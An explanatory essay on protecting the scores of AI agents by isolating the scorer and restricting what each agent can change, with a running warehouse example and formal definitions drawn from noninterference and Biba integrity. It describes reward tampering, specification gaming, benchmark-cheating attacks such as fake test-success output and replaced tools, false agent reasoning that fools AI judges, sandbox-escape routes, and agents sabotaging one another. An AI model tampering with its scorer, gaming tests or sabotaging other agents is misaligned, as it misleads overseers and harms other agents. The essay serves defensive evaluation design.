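# Mechanism sandboxing in multi-agent environments: separating action from scoring and limiting what agents can change

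## The idea and the terms it needs

Mechanism sandboxing is a way to protect the scores of AI agents that share an environment. It keeps the scoring where the agents cannot act and lets each agent change only a listed set of things in the shared environment. These restrictions matter because an agent can raise its score either by doing the task or by interfering with whatever produces the score.

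Suppose two agents, A and B, deliver parcels in a simulated warehouse. The operator keeps a shared ledger, with one entry per delivery under the name of the agent that made it, and pays one credit per entry. In one shift, A delivers 6 parcels and B delivers 4. But the ledger is an ordinary file in the warehouse's software that B has permission to write to, and B edits it to show 10 entries under its own name. The operator pays A 6 credits and B 10, and concludes that B is the better courier. If the operator also uses the payments as a training signal, it trains B to keep adding false entries.

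The first restriction would move the ledger out of the warehouse. A separate program, on a machine that neither agent can reach, would count the parcels as they arrive at the delivery bay and write the entries. The ledger would then show 6 and 4. The second restriction could leave the ledger where it is and let B change little more than its own position and which parcel it is carrying. B's attempt to write to the ledger would then fail, like an attempt to save changes to a read-only file.

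Either restriction is enough in this small case, but either can fail on its own if B finds other ways to raise its score. Suppose the ledger is safely outside the warehouse, but B can reprint the labels that show who brought each parcel. If B relabels 3 of A's parcels, the outside program counts correctly but gives 3 for A and 7 for B. Preventing this requires a limit on what B can change inside the warehouse. Or suppose the agents have to claim their deliveries by writing in their own rows of the ledger. B must then be allowed to change its own row, so it can claim 10 deliveries. Preventing that requires a count that does not rely on what B reports.

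### The vocabulary

An *agent* is any program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition for agents built on large language models: they run tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The *environment* is the shared world in which the agents act, here the warehouse with its floor, parcels and files. Its *state variables* are all the quantities, files, settings and records in it whose values can change. How many of these a designer needs to write down depends on the agent's job. The positions of the dirt and the obstacles may be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) remark in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, while an agent acting in the wider world may require the state of the entire universe.

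An agent's *action space* is everything it can do in the environment, which is often more than the designer has in mind. The warehouse operator thinks of driving, lifting and setting down, but B can also write to a file. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turn actions into outcomes, scores or payments, in this case "one credit per entry". The term comes from economics, where mechanism design is the study of how to choose such rules (for an auction, say) when participants pursue their own interests.

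The *scorer* is the program, model or person that computes the score. Papers on benchmarks also call it a verifier, grader or judge. The *evaluation space* consists of the scorer, its settings, its reference data and the record of scores. In the warehouse, these are the counting program, the price per entry, the list of addresses where parcels should end up, and the ledger. Everitt and colleagues define a similar space, which they call the reward process, and include in it the machinery that collects data for the scorer. Under that definition, the scanners at the delivery bay need protection too.

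A *submission* is the declared output that may pass from the agents to the scorer, here the parcels at the bay. Nothing else may pass through the wall, but the scorer needs this input to have something to score. As the relabelled parcels show, even a correct scoring function can give a misleading result if the agent influenced the function's inputs outside the intended path. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) make this point in *BenchShield*, a system that checks agent benchmarks for ways of cheating.

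*AlphaDiana* (2026) describes a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The agent selects actions, the environment executes the admissible ones, and the scorer evaluates the final answer without directly touching the environment. Many real set-ups separate these roles less clearly. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) observe in *RewardHackingAgents* that when a language-model agent's task is to build a machine-learning model, the scorer is often a script in the same folder that the agent edits. They therefore distinguish a reported metric, which comes from the script as the agent left it, from a true metric, which comes from a trusted reference. B's reported metric is 10 and its true metric is 4.

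A gap between the two numbers does not prove tampering, though. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiments, a control agent that edited nothing still produced mismatches in 7 of 120 runs with one language model and 4 of 120 with another. They label a mismatch inconclusive unless they have separate evidence, such as a change to the scoring script. The warehouse operator would need the same caution, because a jammed scanner can also make the ledger differ from what is on the floor.

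The last term is the *write set*, the list of state variables that a given agent has permission to change. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), on agents that work through a computer's command line, has a compact formal version:

$$\operatorname{writes}(P) \subseteq W$$

Here $W$ is the part of the file system open to changes, and $P$ is the process the agent starts, plus all of that process's descendants. Including the descendants prevents the agent from launching a helper program to do the forbidden writing. In *FutureSim* (2026), for example, agents make forecasts while past world events replay day by day. The file with the questions and the agent's own forecasts is read-only, and the agent can write only in its own workspace. The same setup in the warehouse would let B read the ledger but not change it.

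### Tampering and poor scoring rules

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without achieving what the designer intended. B's false entries are one kind of it, *tampering*, in which an agent raises its score by changing the scorer, its inputs or its records instead of doing the task. An agent can also leave all of these alone and exploit a poor scoring rule that the scorer applies exactly as written. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another example, an agent in a boat-racing game got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went round in circles hitting the same ones and never finished the race.

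B could do something similar by setting down a parcel at the bay, picking it up again and delivering it a second time. The ledger would accurately record each delivery, so moving it out of B's reach would not help. The natural repair is a rule that credits each parcel only once. But the operator could also remove delivered parcels from B's write set, so either the rule or the permissions could be considered at fault. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI researchers, treats gaming the training signal and breaking the constraints of the environment as separate categories, but calls its categories "somewhat overlapping". That seems right, though the distinction is useful for choosing a repair even when a case does not fit neatly into one category.

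Researchers also disagree about the terms. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" only for improper influence on the reward process itself, which excludes gaming a reward function. They distinguish tampering with the implemented reward function (its code or its output) from tampering with the information that reaches it. B's false entries would be the first kind and the relabelled parcels the second. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, instead treats reward tampering as a form of specification gaming and compares it to hacking an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, sorts cases by where the exploit happens. It places fooling a judge at the evaluator level, and rewriting tests, tampering with rewards, and exploiting tools and logs at the environment level.

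The two kinds of hacking are separate problems for a designer, but an agent's training may connect them. Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating, starting with flattery of the user's political views, and then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code. The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had not been trained to do so. A model that had not been trained on the series of tasks never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials. Anthropic stresses that the set-up was artificial, and the rate was tiny. Still, the result gives some reason not to assume that a badly chosen scoring rule is harmless just because agents cannot change their recorded scores.

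### How this differs from an ordinary sandbox

In computer security, a sandbox is a restricted environment for running untrusted software. The broadest definition in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, is an environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from all system resources except those it is authorized to use. For AI agents, the usual purpose is to protect the outside world. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is meant to let evaluators test what an agent can do without exposing sensitive systems and data. It classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, the host machine it must not escape to or compromise, and the network it may contact. According to UK AISI, the main current worry is that agents will damage infrastructure by accident.

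A sandbox of this sort would not have helped the warehouse operator, because the ledger was inside the simulation with B. B never left the simulation, contacted no outside server and damaged no machine. Mechanism sandboxing protects the score from the agents, whether or not anything else needs protection from them. The two kinds of sandboxing share many techniques, and under the NIST definition one could call the ledger a resource that B has no authorization to use, but someone first has to recognize the score as an asset. In UK AISI's design, the controlling software sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. That would be a sensible place for a scorer as well, though containment alone gives no reason to put it there.

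Everitt and colleagues state that tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment in which its rewards are computed. They cite a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set the score directly from inside the game. Designers commonly assume that an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task. Krakovna and colleagues write that this assumption holds for an agent in a sandboxed simulator and fails for one acting in the real world. The condition that Everitt and colleagues give is more accurate, because the warehouse is a simulator and the assumption fails there too.

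"Mechanism sandboxing" is not an established term. The idea draws on research on reward tampering, the integrity of agent benchmarks, mechanism design and computer security. Computer security contributes the most concepts, including isolation, privilege separation, least privilege (a program should hold only the permissions its job requires) and noninterference, a formal definition of separation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses the similar term "sandbox economy" for a different idea, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, more or less sealed off from the human economy.

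### Why several agents make it harder

The operator of a single agent has to work out what that agent can reach. Adding a second agent makes each one part of the other's environment. B might be able to change state variables that A's score depends on, such as A's position, parcels and files. Even the false ledger entries can hurt A directly. Suppose the operator splits a fixed pot of 10 credits in proportion to ledger entries. A gets 6 credits if the ledger is accurate. If B has 10 entries in the ledger, A gets only 6/16 of the pot, or 3.75 credits, for the same six deliveries.

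Agents can interfere with each other even when no score is at stake. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had three copies of one model rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began sabotage. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and deployed code disguised as another agent's. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In the warehouse, then, B may have caused A's low count, and an entry under A's name may not come from A. A write set that protects only the scorer would not prevent either problem.

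Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses poker to show how quickly such situations become more complex. By his count, two players of Texas Hold'em face about 2.8 trillion possible combinations of cards, and a third player raises the number roughly a thousandfold. These counts leave out betting, which is harder because each player has to infer the others' cards from bets that may be bluffs.

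Manheim sorts the failures that agents cause one another into five classes, two of which fit what B does. In *input spoofing*, an opponent adds false evidence to the data a victim agent learns from, such as false reviews in a rating system. *Goal co-option* is more direct, because the opponent controls the system the victim runs on or relies on, and can change, for instance, scoring rules or labels stored outside the victim. Manheim cites an attack by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert in which flipping a limited number of training labels made a classifier perform worse. B's relabelled parcels resemble the false reviews, and its ledger entries resemble the flipped labels. The victim in the warehouse is the operator, but it could also be A, if A learns its routes by copying whichever courier has the most entries.

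The two restrictions affect these classes unequally. Goal co-option needs access to the victim's system, and both restrictions remove that access. Spoofing is harder to prevent because a rating system has to let customers write reviews. A write set can restrict who posts a review and under which name, but it cannot ensure that the review is true. Manheim's examples mostly involve one opponent and one victim, or agents that cause damage unintentionally, such as those in his model whose separate contributions together cross a catastrophic threshold. He leaves aside groups of agents that coordinate to manipulate a system.

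## Keeping the scoring apart from the acting

Moving the ledger to a machine B cannot reach stops B from adding false entries. But "cannot reach" is too vague to check, because B still affects that machine whenever it sets down a parcel at the bay. A usable definition has to allow this effect and rule out all others.

Let a *run* be everything the agents do from the start of a task to its end. The scoring is separate from the acting if any two runs that deliver the same submission receive the same score, whatever else the agents did:

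$$\operatorname{sub}(r_1) = \operatorname{sub}(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{score}(r_1) = \operatorname{score}(r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are any two possible runs of the same task, $\operatorname{sub}(r)$ is the submission, and $\operatorname{score}(r)$ lists the scores of all the agents. The formula means that someone with only the submission and the scorer's own data could work out every score. If the scorer uses random numbers, both runs must use the same ones, or the scores could differ by chance.

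Suppose a trusted program takes a snapshot of the warehouse bay at the end of the shift. The snapshot lists each parcel and the courier named on its label, and the scorer counts from this list. In one run, B delivers 4 parcels and leaves the old ledger alone. In another, B delivers the same 4 parcels but also edits the ledger to show 10 entries under its own name. The two snapshots are identical, so A gets 6 credits and B gets 4 both times. Under the earlier scheme, in which the operator paid by the ledger, B would have received 4 credits in the first run and 10 in the second.

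One such pair of runs is enough to show that separation fails. Proving that it holds is harder, because there may always be an untried action that would break it, and because the definition compares pairs of runs, so the record of a single run is not enough. The definition also does not cover some kinds of cheating, such as relabelling A's parcels, because that changes the submission.

### Noninterference

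This definition is a form of noninterference, a security property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for computers with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To test this, take any sequence of commands $w$, delete every command that came from group $G$, and check whether a user $u$ in the other group would see any difference:

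$$\operatorname{view}_u(w) = \operatorname{view}_u(P_G(w))$$

Here $\operatorname{view}_u(w)$ is what $u$ sees after the sequence $w$, and $P_G(w)$ is the same sequence without $G$'s commands. The equality must hold for every sequence and every such user. One of Goguen and Meseguer's examples applies the same test to the set of commands that create, change or delete a file. If these commands do not interfere with $u$, $u$ always reads the same thing from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the system still reports to $u$ that it does not exist, even after someone has created it.

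This requirement is far too strong if the couriers are $G$ and the scorer is $u$. Deleting everything A and B did leaves an empty bay, so the scorer would have to give the same result for ten delivered parcels as for none. Goguen and Meseguer also define *channel control*, under which two groups may affect each other only through a given set of commands. If the couriers may affect the scorer only by setting down parcels, an honest courier would still fail the test, because deleting B's driving and lifting leaves B with nothing to set down.

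*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes the same problem in a device that encrypts network messages. Messages arrive on one side in plain text. Each message's body must go through an encryption unit and its header through a bypass, and nothing may pass directly to the network side. Requiring noninterference between the two sides would block even correctly encrypted messages, while dropping the requirement would let everything through.

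The solution, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, is to treat the intermediary as a separate party. The test then deletes an action of the first party only if the intermediary does not act after it. In the warehouse, the intermediary is the snapshot program. The test keeps everything A and B did before the snapshot and deletes everything they did afterwards, and the score must not change. B therefore cannot improve its score for the shift by moving parcels after the snapshot is taken.

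The definition of separation is stricter than Rushby's test in one respect. Rushby's test keeps everything that happened before the snapshot, so it would pass a scorer that also read a copy of the ledger made at that moment. The definition compares runs with the same declared submission and would fail this scorer, because two runs can have the same parcels at the bay but different ledgers. As Rushby remarks of his encryption device, specifying what the intermediaries must do is a separate problem from requiring that all traffic go through them.

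Rushby also connects noninterference to ordinary access permissions. One condition in his theorem is that if one party can alter a storage location and another can observe it, the security policy must allow the first to influence the second. A designer can apply this condition by listing everything the agents can change and everything the scorer reads. Any item on both lists is a possible path to the score. The ledger is on both lists in the original warehouse. In the repaired one, the scorer reads only the snapshot and its own price list, and the couriers can change neither.

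The theorem assumes that the permissions describe the machine correctly. A program must change only the locations it has permission to alter, and its output must depend only on those it has permission to observe. If a bug lets B write to a protected file, the permission lists are wrong and the check can't be relied on.

### A separated run from start to finish

Zheng and colleagues divide an evaluation into six stages: setup, the agent phase, the submission, scoring, collection of the score, and release of results. Their system, BenchShield, contains a small formal model of these stages. A model checker (a program that explores the states a model can reach) searches it for violations. The checker also checks that an honest agent can still obtain a score, since a system that accepted nothing would be safe but useless. These checks apply only to the model, so someone still has to show that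 the actual machine's file permissions and network controls match it.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a system that carries out much the same stages for agents that write software. SplitBench gives a good idea of what each stage involves in practice.

During setup, the operator starts the warehouse from a clean copy and stores the price list and the correct addresses outside it. Nothing from an earlier shift may remain, including notes that B left for itself. A clean disk may not be enough if agents can store files elsewhere. Language model providers often offer file storage through the same connection as the model, so SplitBench by default forwards only requests to the model itself.

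In the agent phase, A and B work. They can change things on the warehouse floor, but they cannot read or change anything that belongs to the scorer.

Then the couriers stop and the snapshot program records the bay. Similarly, SplitBench compares every file in certain declared directories with the original version and copies only the changed files, up to a limit on their number and size. It does not copy running programs or files outside those directories. This defeats a known attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In that attack, an agent replaces a download tool that the tests use later, and the replacement installs a test program that always reports success. SplitBench never copies the replaced tool because it is outside the declared directories.

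The scorer now calculates 6 and 4 from the snapshot. It also needs a rule for handling errors. SplitBench counts a crash, timeout or malformed answer as a failed test if it occurs where the agent's code is in control. If its own infrastructure breaks down, SplitBench gives the attempt no verdict, so the attempt never counts as a pass.

The operator's payment system reads the score directly from the scorer. If the scorer left its result in a file inside the warehouse, B could edit that file just as it edited the ledger. Finally, the operator decides what A and B may learn about the result. SplitBench reports the result only to whoever runs the benchmark, not to the agent.

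Zheng and colleagues attach seven integrity conditions to these stages. The failures in the table come from a version of the warehouse where the couriers have to work out some addresses because labels are damaged.

| Condition | What it requires | A failure in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation integrity | Agents cannot see protected information. | B reads the list of correct addresses. |
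| I2, authority integrity | Agents cannot control anything that belongs to the scoring. | B raises its own price per parcel. |
| I3, handoff integrity | Only the declared submission enters the scoring. | The scorer loads a settings file that B left at the bay. |
| I4, reward provenance | The reported score comes from the scorer's trusted output. | The payment system reads the score from a file that B can edit. |
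| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed output never count as success. | The scorer crashes, and the operator's system pays B in full. |
| I6, release and reset integrity | Feedback, logs and leftover files do not leak protected information or carry over into later runs. | A published log shows the correct addresses, and the next shift uses them again. |
| I7, semantic adequacy | What the scorer accepts is what the designer wanted. | B delivers empty boxes, and the scorer counts them as parcels. |

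Separation, as defined above, covers only part of this list. It fails when a violation of I2, I3 or I4 gives different scores to two runs with the same declared submission. Violations of I5 break separation only in some cases. If B crashes the scorer by filling up its disk, the score depends on something outside the submission, so separation fails. But if an unreadable label crashes the scorer, every run that submits this label gets the same undeserved payment, and separation holds. Separation doesn't cover I1 and much of I6, which concern what the agents know, or I7, which concerns meaning. The formal model enforces the first six conditions and only records the seventh for review. None of the isolation mechanisms that Zheng and colleagues tested removed failures of I5 or I7.

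### Cases that strain the definition

Many scorers read the agent's own record of its work. This breaks separation if the designer has not declared that record part of the submission. For example, if the submission is only the set of parcels at the bay, a scorer that also reads B's diary violates the definition. Adding the diary to the submission would make the same scorer satisfy the definition, but B could then earn credit by writing a better diary.

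*Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows how much such a diary can affect scoring. The experiment used 800 records of agents performing tasks on the web, with the agents' reasoning rewritten but their actions and observations unchanged. The rewriting raised AI judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Better instructions and more computation for the judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. Separating scoring from acting therefore achieves little if the submission includes the agent's own account and the scorer believes it. A log kept by the warehouse's own machinery is safer evidence than one kept by B, provided that B cannot write to it. With several agents, B's diary may also contain false statements about A.

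Submissions that contain executable code are harder to handle. Suppose B submits a route-planning program, and the scorer has to run it to judge its routes. The program starts only after B has stopped acting. If it overwrites the score with a 10, every run that submits this program gets a 10. This satisfies the definition, although the program has plainly tampered with the scoring.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists two separate flaws. In the first, the agent and the scorer share an environment, or even a process. In the second, the scorer directly parses or executes data the agent controls. Moving the scorer to another machine fixes the first flaw but can leave the second. Houlamy and colleagues give the example of the standard scoring program for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The program applies the agent's changes in a fresh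 container, runs the tests, and determines the result from the test log. The agent's code runs during those tests and can print lines reporting success. The scoring program catches this only if the test command also ends with an error.

SplitBench solves this by treating the running of submitted code as part of the agent's acting, and the text that the code returns as the real submission. One of its tasks is to extend a small programming language so that an expression selecting every second letter of "abcdef" returns "ace". One environment runs the agent's code on the expression and returns the output. A trusted program outside that environment, which Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle, holds the answer "ace" and compares the output with it. Submitted code that takes over the first environment can return any text, but a message saying that all tests passed is marked wrong because it doesn't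 match "ace".

This works only if the scorer handles the returned text safely. SplitBench accepts a single value of limited size in a declared format. Houlamy and colleagues found that one of their own Oracles used a number reported by the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. They also make an exception for regression tests (which check that old features still work), where a false report can still affect the verdict. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found scorers that opened the agent's file with a loading function that can run instructions hidden in the file.

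Tests can also interfere with each other. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python version first and then the C version in the same environment, so the Python version can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs each test, or group of tests that belong together, in a fresh environment and destroys it afterwards.

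Feedback between rounds can reveal the correct answer to agents even when separation holds within every round. Suppose each courier delivers one parcel per shift to the same customer, whose correct address is one of eight, and learns after the shift whether the delivery counted. B can find the address in at most 7 shifts by trying a new one each time. If A and B try different addresses and share their results, they need at most 4. I6 covers this kind of leak, and withholding all feedback, as SplitBench does, prevents it. An operator who trains agents on their scores can't withhold all feedback, because the training signal is feedback, but can limit how much each score reveals, for instance by changing the addresses between shifts.

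When the scorer remembers earlier rounds, the definition has to compare whole sequences of submissions, since the score in the third shift may depend on the first two. The same extension handles a game that continues indefinitely, with scores at every step and no final submission. Let $o_t(r)$ be the snapshot that the scorer receives at step $t$ of run $r$. The scoring is separate if two runs with the same snapshots up to that step also have the same scores up to it:

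$$o_k(r_1) = o_k(r_2) \text{ for all } k \le t \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{score}_k(r_1) = \operatorname{score}_k(r_2) \text{ for all } k \le t$$

How well this condition protects the scoring depends on what the snapshot contains. If the snapshot includes the entire warehouse, with any false ledger entries, nearly any scorer satisfies the condition, so it provides no protection. The snapshot program must also record the whole bay at a single moment, because the agents keep moving while it runs. If it takes ten seconds to scan the bay from left to right, B can carry a parcel from the left end to the right end during the scan and have it counted twice.

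Negotiation is harder still. If two agents haggle over a price, the operator could treat signed contracts as the submission and ignore the conversation. But an operator who also wants to score honesty needs the conversation, which consists entirely of the agents' own statements. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that settings such as multi-turn negotiation and open-ended exploration may need a different lifecycle from theirs. BenchShield also treats all the agents in an evaluation as a single untrusted party unless someone specifies their separate roles, and it does not guarantee that one agent's private information stays hidden from another. This simplification is reasonable for protecting the scorer, because it makes no difference which agent tampers. But protecting the scorer does not help A when B blocks the aisle all afternoon. If A delivers 3 parcels, a separated scorer gives it 3 credits,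 the same as if A had been slow.

### Separation is not secrecy

Separation limits what agents can do to the scorer, and secrecy limits what they can learn from it. Both are noninterference requirements, but they restrict information flow in opposite directions, and a system can meet one without meeting the other. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users isolated only if no information flows into or out of the group.

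In the shift with the damaged labels, if the list of correct addresses is locked away but B can edit the scoring program, B can give itself full marks without knowing a single address. Zheng and colleagues note this combination, in which hidden tests may remain secret while the scorer is writable. If instead the scorer is out of B's reach but the operator has published the addresses on a website, B can look them up, deliver every parcel correctly and get full credit.

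Separation even guarantees that B gets that credit, because the definition requires the same score for the same submission, and a courier who worked out the addresses from the labels would leave the same parcels at the bay. A separated scorer that sees only results therefore cannot penalize copying. Zheng and colleagues document a real case in which an agent downloaded the answers from a public repository and an isolated scorer accepted them. Atinafu and Cohen likewise record tampering with the scorer and leakage of test data as separate outcomes. The operator can keep the answers secret or ask the agents to submit their working as well, but asking for their working brings back the problem of agents describing their own work.

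Separating scoring from acting can require little secrecy. In SplitBench, only the hidden test data (such as the expected answers) and a random seed have to stay secret. The operator chooses a new seed for each run. Some tests use the seed to generate their inputs, so an agent that knew it could work out those inputs in advance. The scoring code can be public, as long as its author keeps the expected answers out of it. Submitted code sees the test inputs while it runs, but its environment has no network connection through which to pass them on. Houlamy and colleagues do not claim to protect answers that are already public. An agent may have seen a benchmark's published solutions in its training data, which separating the machines cannot prevent.

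## Limiting which variables each agent can change

A separate scorer counts only the parcels that A delivers to the bay, so B can still lower A's score by keeping A away from the bay. To prevent this, the operator has to limit what B can change inside the warehouse. The same limits protect the ledger when there is no separate machine to store it on.

Let $W_i$ be the write set of agent $i$, and let $E$ be the set of *evaluation variables*, the state variables that make up the evaluation space, such as the ledger and the price list. The basic rule is that no write set contains an evaluation variable:

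$$W_i \cap E = \varnothing \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

In the warehouse, $W_A$ could contain A's position and the parcel A is carrying. $W_B$ could contain B's position, the parcel B is carrying, and the lock on a door. Neither set overlaps $E$, so the rule holds. The operator would break the rule by letting B fill in its own row of the ledger. $W_A$ and $W_B$ can overlap, since both couriers may need to open the same door.

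The agents must also be unable to edit the record of which variables each agent may change. If B can edit that record, B can add the ledger to $W_B$.

### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

The operator can list the variables B may change, or list the ones B may not change and permit the rest. Both methods give the same result if the operator remembers every variable. Suppose the operator installs a label printer and forgets to update the list. With a list of permitted variables, B cannot use the printer, and the operator finds out if B needs it and gets stuck. With a list of forbidden variables, B can reprint the labels on A's parcels, and nothing alerts the operator to the mistake.

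This is the reasoning behind *fail-safe defaults*, one of the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describe it as basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". The slides also list least privilege, under which the permitted list should include only what the agent's job requires. B's job requires it to move and to carry parcels. If the door can stay open all day, B doesn't need to control the lock, and the operator should remove it from $W_B$.

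Designers often grant permissions in bundles. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes three tiers for agents that write software. The read-only tier covers browsing code and analysing logs, the sandbox-edit tier covers changing and testing code in an isolated workspace, and the full-access tier includes network access, credentials and deployment. Tiers are easier to administer than individual lists of permissions, but they are coarse. Read literally, these tiers would give an agent that needs to contact one website the power to deploy software as well.

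Current coding agents often combine permitted and forbidden lists. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, reports that OpenAI's Codex marks certain folders read-only, including the version-control records and Codex's own folder, even when they lie inside a folder the agent may write to. The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code also accepts prohibitions inside wider permissions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that any level of settings can add a prohibition and no level can remove one added elsewhere. Used this way, a forbidden list is fairly harmless because it can only shrink the write set. Forgetting an entry still leaves a gap, but only within what the permitted list already allows.

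### Checking every change

A list works only if the system checks every attempted change against it. *Complete mediation*, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, requires a check on every access to every object. Suppose the warehouse software checks B's ordinary commands, but B's robot also has a maintenance port that accepts commands without checking them. B can write to the ledger through the port, whatever $W_B$ contains.

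*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a test in which three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, tried to write a marker file outside the workspace by four routes: the agent's own file tool, a redirected shell command, a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), and a path that climbs out of the folder. In the default and edit modes, Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt stopped the writes. In the mode that bypasses approvals, only Gemini CLI's file tool checked the path. A check in the file tool alone is of little use if the agent can also open a shell.

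It also matters where the check runs. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose agents and found that all four enforce file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. An attacker who takes over the part that reads messages may then be able to switch off the check as well. Written instructions are weaker still because they work only through the language model, so later text in the conversation can override them.

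*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* gives a full specification with the check in a better place. Besides confining writes to the working folder $W$, it sets three more limits on the agent's process $P$ and that process's descendants:

$$\operatorname{reads}(P) \subseteq W \cup R, \qquad \operatorname{net}(P) = \varnothing, \qquad \operatorname{wall}(P) \le T$$

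The process may read only $W$ and a fixed set $R$ of system folders, has no network connection, and must finish within time $T$, which was 10 seconds in the experiments. Before the agent's command starts, a launcher cuts off the network, and the new process then gives up the ability to gain further privileges and installs a table of folder rights. The table allows reading files, listing folders and running programs in both $R$ and $W$, but allows writing, creating and removing files only in $W$. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks any write outside $W$, whichever program attempts it.

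The alternative is to inspect the commands. *Harness Engineering* found this approach in the coding agent OpenCode, which parses commands and applies permission rules but has no isolation from the operating system. A parser has to recognize every way a command might write a file, whereas the kernel handles the write itself.

An agent can still damage anything inside its write set, even when the set is perfectly enforced. The specification therefore adds a filter that rejects commands matching patterns for mass deletion or for programs that copy themselves until the machine stalls. Because the filter is a forbidden list, it catches only the patterns someone thought to include.

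When agents share a variable, a change can also pass every permission check and still destroy another agent's work. Suppose A and B both have permission to edit a delivery plan. A reads the plan, B updates it, and A then saves its own version over B's. In a second test in *Ring-0 by Default*, something other than the agent changed a file after the agent read it but before the agent wrote to it. Only Claude Code's built-in file tools checked for this.

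Agents may need to change some variables, but only in certain ways. An agent in *FutureSim* must be able to revise its forecasts, but the file that shows them is read-only. To make a revision, the agent calls a submission tool, which takes a forecast for one open question with at most five possible outcomes, and the environment updates the records. Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement a *protected subsystem*, a collection of programs and data that outsiders can use only through designated entry points. In the warehouse, B would ask to move one square north instead of writing its new position into the software, and the warehouse would move it if the square were free.

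### Biba's integrity rule

Computer security has a general version of the rule about write sets. In 1977, Ken Biba proposed three policies for protecting data against improper changes. His *strict integrity* policy is the one that people usually mean by "the Biba model", as Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, explains. Every program $s$ and every piece of data $o$ gets an integrity level, written $i(s)$ or $i(o)$, and two conditions apply:

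$$s \text{ may read } o \text{ only if } i(s) \le i(o), \qquad s \text{ may write } o \text{ only if } i(o) \le i(s)$$

Suppose the counting program and everything in $E$ have level 2, and the couriers and everything on the warehouse floor have level 1. The writing condition stops A and B from changing anything in $E$, so with two levels it has the same effect as $W_i \cap E = \varnothing$. But the reading condition stops the counting program from looking at the parcels, because they have a lower level than it does. Strict integrity therefore keeps contaminated data out of the ledger by keeping out all data about deliveries, much as plain noninterference did.

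Biba's other policies relax the reading condition. Under the *low-water mark* policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest data it has read. The counting program could then look at the bay, but it would fall to level 1 and could no longer write in the ledger. The *ring* policy keeps the writing condition and lets programs read data at any level, relying on each program to check what it reads. A scorer needs something like the ring policy, so its reliability depends on how well it checks the data it reads.

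Some trust of this kind seems unavoidable. Purdue University's *Integrity*, another set of slides, points out that a program must read a secret to leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything.

With only these two levels, Biba's rule does not protect the couriers from each other, because A and B are both at level 1, as are the parcels, the aisles and the doors.

### The locked door

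Suppose A's shortest route to the bay goes through the door whose lock is in $W_B$. B locks the door at the start of the shift, so A has to take a longer route and delivers 2 parcels instead of 6. The ledger shows 2 entries under A's name. B never wrote to the ledger and made only permitted changes.

The rule about write sets did not prevent this because it covers only direct changes. The lock affects A's route, the route affects which parcels arrive, and the parcels determine the ledger. The operator cannot ban every chain from $W_B$ to $E$, because B's honest deliveries form one too. A better target is that B may affect its own entries through the parcels it delivers, but may not affect A's entries at all. This is still too strict for a shared building, because B's position has to stay in $W_B$, and B can block A by parking in the doorway even if the operator removes the lock from $W_B$.

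The scoring in this example is still separate from the acting, since the ledger correctly counts the parcels at the bay. Disjoint write sets do not guarantee this separation. Suppose the counting program doubles the score when a notice in the warehouse lists the shift as short-staffed. If B may edit the notice and the operator forgot to include it in $E$, the same parcels can receive different scores. The operator can fix this by putting everything the scorer reads, except the submission, into $E$.

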